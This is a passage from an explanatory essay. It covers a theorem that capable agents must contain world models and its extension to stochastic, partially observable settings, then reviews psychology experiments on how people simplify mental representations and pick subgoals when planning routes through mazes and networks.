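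The theorem shows that capable agents can't save effort by leaving out the information a world model would contain, but it doesn't show that they plan with such a model. It concerns the information in an agent's behaviour, not how the agent stores or uses it. An agent with an enormous table of actions for every goal would satisfy the theorem even if it never predicted anything.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomize, provided their failure rate is below 1/2, and to partially observable environments. The guarantee is weaker for randomizing agents. For a transition with probability 0.5, goals of depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the largest possible error is 0.12 instead of 0.075. Cifuentes also proves a version for less general agents, which need to handle only goals with two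 alternative sequences.

### How people simplify problems

Psychologists have tested whether people choose the level of detail in a similar way. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2022), Mark Ho, David Abel and colleagues proposed that a person planning a route represents only some of the obstacles. In their model, the value of a simplified representation is the utility of the resulting plan minus a penalty for each obstacle included. An obstacle is worth including only if leaving it out would lower the plan's utility by more than the penalty.

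In their first experiment, participants moved a circle through mazes on an 11 × 11 grid, each with seven obstacles. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The researchers analysed the answers of 161 people. Participants were more aware of the obstacles that the model predicted they would include, and often hardly noticed the others.

People's reports of their own awareness may be unreliable, so later experiments used other measures. In one, the obstacles disappeared once participants started moving, so participants had to plan beforehand. Others tested how well people remembered where the obstacles had been, or hid the obstacles and recorded which ones people uncovered with the mouse. The model predicted these results too.

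Ho and colleagues also considered several rival explanations. People might notice whatever lies close to their route, represent the whole maze and save effort only by searching it selectively, or attend to bottlenecks that many routes pass through. The model still helped to predict people's responses after the researchers accounted for these possibilities. The results are evidence against the view that people always plan with a complete representation, although nearness and selective search may also play a part.

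The experiments don't explain how people find a good simplification. Seven obstacles have 2⁷ = 128 subsets, and planning with every subset to find the best one would take far more work than planning once with all seven. People must use some method that takes less work, and they are unlikely to calculate the best subset each time because of the regress of deciding how to decide.

Carlos Correa and colleagues studied how people divide a task into subgoals in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2023). In their model, a good subgoal reduces the work of planning without making the route much worse. They compared the model's predictions with those of other theories on all 11,117 possible connected networks of eight places. They then taught 806 participants to navigate networks from a random sample of 30, and asked which places they would use as subgoals.

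This model fitted the participants' answers better than two rival theories did. In one, people choose subgoals that let them describe good routes as briefly as possible, and in the other, they look for clusters of closely connected places. But a simple rule that favours places lying on many of the shortest routes between other places fitted the answers even better than the researchers' own model. Correa and colleagues' theory explains why this rule is useful, since such places tend to reduce the work of planning. People may therefore follow a rule that suits their limited computing power without ever calculating how much work planning takes.

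In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (2025), Jason da Silva Castanheira, Nicholas Shea and Stephen Fleming also used mazes, and found that what people represented depended partly on where the obstacles were in relation to one another. People formed a useful simplification more easily when the relevant obstacles were all on one side of the maze, though the strength of this effect varied considerably between individuals. The original model assigns the same effort to representing each obstacle, wherever it is. But if attention works like a spotlight, an irrelevant obstacle may be harder to leave out when it is beside a relevant one than when it is on the far side of the maze. The effort a representation takes would then depend on the layout of the obstacles in it as well as their number.
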